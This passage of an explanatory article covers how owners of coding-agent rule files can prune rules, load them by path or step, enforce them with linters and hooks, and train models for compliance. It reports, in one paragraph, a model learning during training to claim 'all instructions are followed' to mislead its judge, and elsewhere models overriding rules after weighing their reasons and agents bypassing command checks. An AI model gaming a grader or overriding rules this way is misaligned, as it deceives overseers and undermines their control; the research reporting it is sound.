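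*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic made a larger cut, removing over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. The company dropped strict rules, tool-use examples and duplicate instructions. It also replaced an instruction to write no code comments by default, and never more than one short line, with an instruction to match the surrounding code. The old rule had restrained earlier models that often wrote incorrect comments, but it was wrong whenever a user wanted thorough documentation. Anthropic also found sessions in which the system prompt, skills and user gave conflicting instructions about comments. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but it had to think harder to do so.

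Not everything that left the prompt disappeared. Anthropic moved its detailed instructions on code review and verification into skills.

Neither company published measurements of compliance. Anthropic reports "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations", but an agent can score well on those and still break a project's rules. Lopopolo gives no figures for how often agents followed the rules before or after the change. In October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI also removed much of the detailed style guidance from its public description of how its models should behave. That design choice was based on the view that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, and it doesn't show any effect on compliance.

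Users can't copy Anthropic's cut directly. A model developer can drop a rule once its newer models behave well without it, but no model can infer that a project keeps all its type definitions in one file. Anthropic recommends devoting most of CLAUDE.md to unexpected details like this.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, came closer to measuring the effect of pruning. They wrote 29 rules from the corrections one programmer gave coding agents over about two months, then tested six models on 19 tasks. The models satisfied 31.6% of the programmer's preferences with no rules, 55.0% with all 29 rules, and 54.0% with only the rules relevant to the task. The last two figures differ by about two checks out of 174. In a later experiment with simulated users, showing only the relevant rules lowered the share of responses with a violation by 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points. Irrelevant rules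 therefore seem to do a little harm.

Contradictory and outdated rules are better candidates for deletion. In Claude Code, the `/doctor prompt-audit` command makes Claude search a user's instruction files for contradictions, references to missing files and rules written for older models. Claude proposes edits and changes nothing until the user approves them.

### Loading rules only where they apply

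A path-scoped rule reaches the model only when the agent works with certain files. In Claude Code, the user saves the rule in a separate file that begins with a pattern, such as one matching every file in the `api` folder. When Claude reads, writes or edits a file whose name matches the pattern, the harness adds the rule to the context, so the model doesn't have to recognise that the rule is relevant.

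A mistake in a rule's pattern can go unnoticed. According to Anthropic, an unclosed bracket can make a pattern match nothing, so a rule with no other pattern never loads. If Claude Code can't parse the header that contains the patterns, it loads the rule in every session. Splitting CLAUDE.md into imported files saves no context, since Claude Code loads them together with the main file.

Codex ties rules to folders. Under its prompt, reproduced in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), an AGENTS.md file covers its own folder and everything below it, and the deeper file takes precedence if two conflict. The agent must obey every AGENTS.md file that covers code it changes, but it apparently has to find those below the working folder on its own.

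Some rules apply to activities that no file pattern identifies, such as publishing a release. The owner can put these rules in a skill or in a document that the main file mentions. This saves context, but the agent may never open the skill or document. In Claude Code, GLM-5.1 failed to open two thirds of the skills it needed.

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) measured this risk using the contribution rules of 12 open-source projects. The researchers gave agents 500 programming tasks, the web address of each project's rules, and an instruction to look at the rules before starting. The agents searched for the rules in only 28.9% of runs and followed about 57% of the rules that applied. When the researchers put the rules in a local file and told the agents to read it, compliance rose by an average of 8.75 points, to about 66%, so agents still broke about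 a third of the rules. Most of the four models were smaller versions, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, so the strongest agents may do better.

An owner can reduce the risk by keeping one line in the main file that names the document and when to read it, such as "before publishing a release, read the release guide". The agent then has to remember only that line.

### Delivering a rule at the moment of decision

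Repeating every instruction at the end of a chat improved compliance a lot in MMMT-IF, but a reminder helped only a little in one of Mittal's tests. A harness can instead repeat only the rules that matter for the agent's next step.

In *Decision Context*, Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) built a system that turns users' corrections into rules and gives them to the agent when it needs them. A model rewrites each correction as a short command and records the step at which the agent would have needed it. The harness supplies formatting rules before the agent starts. Between later steps, the harness compares the work so far with the recorded steps and adds any rule that has become relevant.

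The researchers tested the system on 71 scenarios in financial analysis and customer support. In each scenario, the agent received corrections about one case and then had to apply what it had learned to a new task about another, such as a different company. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 10% with no memory, 55% with raw excerpts from earlier sessions and 95% with the full system. The excerpts took up about 1,700 tokens per query and the rules 159.

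Wording seemed to matter. When one intermediate version gave the agent both commands and users' original corrections, the agent followed the commands reliably but often ignored the corrections. A command like "Include the currency with every amount" should therefore work better than a saved remark that the last report lacked a currency.

Formatting rules needed separate treatment because a search by meaning tends to miss them. A rule about currency symbols is unrelated in meaning to a request for a report on Beta Inc., even though it applies to that report. Vahdat and Vaezipoor recommend labelling such rules when saving them, then retrieving them by type.

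A rule delivered at the wrong time can be worse than no rule. In one scenario, the agent scored 100% without any memory, but three earlier versions of the system lowered its score to 0% and another lowered it to 40%. The full system restored it to 100%.

Adding a one-sentence reason to each rule left compliance the same or slightly lower in every model tested. The researchers think the models sometimes evaluated the reason and then overrode the rule. But Chakrabarti found that rules become hard to delete once nobody remembers their purpose, so maintainers still need the reasons. In Claude Code, they can write each reason as an HTML comment on its own line in CLAUDE.md, and the harness removes these comments before passing the file to the model.

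The 95% score doesn't show how much timing or wording contributes, because each version of the system changed several things at once. Some of the gain came from giving the agent information it had never had. Ten scenarios depended on lessons that came from the agent's own failed actions and that no user had stated. The same team built both the system and the benchmark.

Those ten scenarios also make a more direct test harder to interpret, in which the earlier conversation stayed in the context. On 54 scenarios, the agent scored 69% with the conversation alone and 90% when the system added its rules. If all ten were among the 54, they would account for about 15 points of the 21-point gain.

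Preparing the rules took about 25,000 tokens per scenario. Compared with using raw excerpts, the shorter prompts recovered that cost after about four queries.

### Checking rules by program

A program can check a rule whether or not the model remembers it. A linter reports forbidden patterns in code without running it, while a test runs the code and compares the result with the expected one. A hook can start these programs automatically and, as *YUL* (2026) explains, can block an action before it happens. The model then receives the hook's message instead of a result and can try again.

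Lopopolo's team wrote linters whose error messages tell the agent how to fix the problem. The agent gets the instruction right after it breaks the rule and doesn't have to find it in a long file.

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) automatically turns a rule file into checks. It keeps the headings above each rule, so "Use pytest" under "Backend" doesn't become a rule for the whole project. Models rewrite each rule as a complete sentence and write a check for it. Some checks intercept commands before they run, and others search the code for forbidden patterns or examine which parts of the program import which. For rules that require judgment, a judge model issues warnings but can't block anything.

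Sharma tested GPT-5.2 on 300 programming tasks from 12 projects. When the agent had only the rule file, 67.0% of its finished changes had no violations, compared with 88.3% when it also got up to five rounds of feedback from the checks. With feedback, it also solved slightly more tasks (57.3%, up from 53.0%), but the average run took 422 seconds instead of 328.

The same checks gave the agent feedback and scored its work, so the improvement shows that the agent satisfied the checks, which may differ from the rules. When a judge model reviewed the finished changes against the rule files, it found no violations in 30.1% of those made with the checks and 29.2% of those made without them. The judge's scores don't confirm the improvement, though Sharma argues that the judge objected to things the checks don't cover.

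Sharma also reports that only 50.3% of changes had no violations when a judge model gave the feedback, which would make that feedback worse than none. But this figure and the average number of violations both exactly match the judge's own scores for the same changes. The 50.3% may therefore come from the judge and not from the checks, in which case it isn't comparable with the 67.0%.

The checks also raise false alarms. Reviewers examined 384 violations the checks reported in existing code and judged 82.8% of the reports correct. The system interprets ambiguous rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three rival tools in every folder. An owner should repair or remove a check that often blocks correct work, just as hospitals remove irrelevant drug alerts.

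Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence that checks help, because they scored compliance separately from the checks the agent saw. Their system checks simple rules with programs and other rules with a judge model. On one benchmark, adding checks to the relevant rules lowered the share of responses with a violation from 49.8% to 34.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 55.5% to 39.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 84.7% to 68.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On travel-planning tasks, where violations were already much rarer, the checks reduced that share by only 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. The tests used simulated users, and the checks required extra computation.

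A new check may also fail on code that the agent never touched. Ghimire and Damian found that 33 of 184 rules about which parts of a program may import others were already broken on the day developers wrote them. Checking only new changes avoids blocking the agent for existing violations.

Models can write many of these checks, but not reliably. Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks*, gave four models plain descriptions of 113 real rules for Android apps. Within five attempts, the models produced working checks for 30% to 65% of the rules. The range was 57% to 85% when they also got feedback from the compiler and tests, and in some runs extra documentation, but a developer who has only a description of a rule lacks those tests.

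Of the checks that compiled but failed their tests, 87% missed violations. This error is easy to overlook because the check gives the same result as it would if the agent had followed the rule. The owner of a new check should run it on an example that breaks the rule before relying on it.

Many rules can't become checks. Dang and colleagues extracted 1,759 rules from their 12 projects, but only 989 concerned something a program could inspect. After they applied their other criteria, such as leaving out optional advice, 823 remained. The type of check also matters, because about half of the violations happened while the agents were working, for example when they ran tests incorrectly. A linter that reads only the finished code would miss those violations.

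Rules about meaning, intent or quality, such as "explain the important trade-offs", are the hardest for a program to check. A program can partly check other rules. For example, it can confirm that a database change comes with a migration script, but it may not be able to tell whether the script handles every record correctly.

Sharma's system isn't meant to stop a determined attacker, and an agent could bypass its command checks by getting the same result another way. For actions that must never happen, it is safer to deny the agent permission in the harness's settings or withhold the password it would need.

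### Training models on longer lists

Model makers can also train for compliance. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RECAST*, built about 30,000 training examples with an average of 13.4 constraints each, while most earlier collections had three to five per example. They derived the constraints from features of existing answers, such as length or tone, at a total cost of about $175. They first trained small models to imitate good answers, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and is rewarded for the share of constraints each one meets.

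The table shows how often versions of Llama 3.1 8B met every constraint in a prompt.

| Training | 5 constraints | 10 constraints | 15 constraints | All available constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own | 15.5% | 8.0% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Original examples, before the added constraints | 19.5% | 5.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| RECAST examples | 18.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| RECAST examples and reinforcement learning | 17.0% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 6.5% |

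Training on more constraints improved compliance with longer lists, but the final rates were still low. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, met all ten constraints in 19.0% of its answers without this training.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar method on a larger model. Its benchmark has 1,645 conversations with checklists written by experts, and an answer passes only if it meets every item. Reinforcement learning raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 51.4% to 58.1%. On instructions in the system prompt, which most resemble standing instructions, the score rose from 42.4% to 51.5%.

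In early training runs, the model learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge model. The researchers stopped this by adding checklist items that penalised self-praise and unfinished answers.

He and colleagues rewarded an answer only if it met the whole checklist. When they instead rewarded the share of items met, as in RECAST, the average score was lower, at 53.6%, but the model scored higher on following instructions from earlier in a conversation (64.4%, compared with 56.4% under the whole-checklist reward).

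These scores date from November 2025. In the same test, GPT-4.1 scored 62.9% and GPT-5 scored 77.9%, so switching to a newer model can help more than this training did. Neither study tested coding agents with long rule files.

### Sorting ten rules

Suppose the rule file for an online shop contains these ten rules. The owner could sort them as follows.

| Rule | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Write clean, readable code | Delete | The rule is too vague to change what a current model does |
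| Install packages with npm | Delete | The project has since switched to pnpm |
| Use two-space indentation | Enforce by program | A formatter can correct the code after every edit |
| Never edit files in the `generated` folder | Enforce by program | A hook can block the edit |
| Run the tests before every commit | Enforce by program | A hook can run them and block the commit if they fail |
| Never import server code into browser code | Enforce by program | A linter can read the imports |
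| Write a migration script for every database schema change | Load when relevant | The harness can load the rule when the agent opens a schema file |
| Follow the 12-step release procedure | Load when relevant | The steps fit in a skill, with a one-line pointer in the main file |
| Store prices in cents | Keep always loaded | The rule affects many files, and the agent might not guess it |
| Ask before doing anything that can't be undone | Keep always loaded | The need can arise in any task, and no program recognises every case |

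The main file now has two rules and a pointer to the release skill. The owner might keep the rule about tests there too, because an agent that learns of it only when a hook blocks a commit has wasted an attempt. The harness's settings can also block the worst irreversible actions, such as deleting the customer database.

The owner should set up and test the four checks before deleting the text they replace. To find out whether the shorter file itself helps, the owner could run the same tasks with the old and new files, keeping the checks on for both, and count how often the agent asks before an irreversible action.
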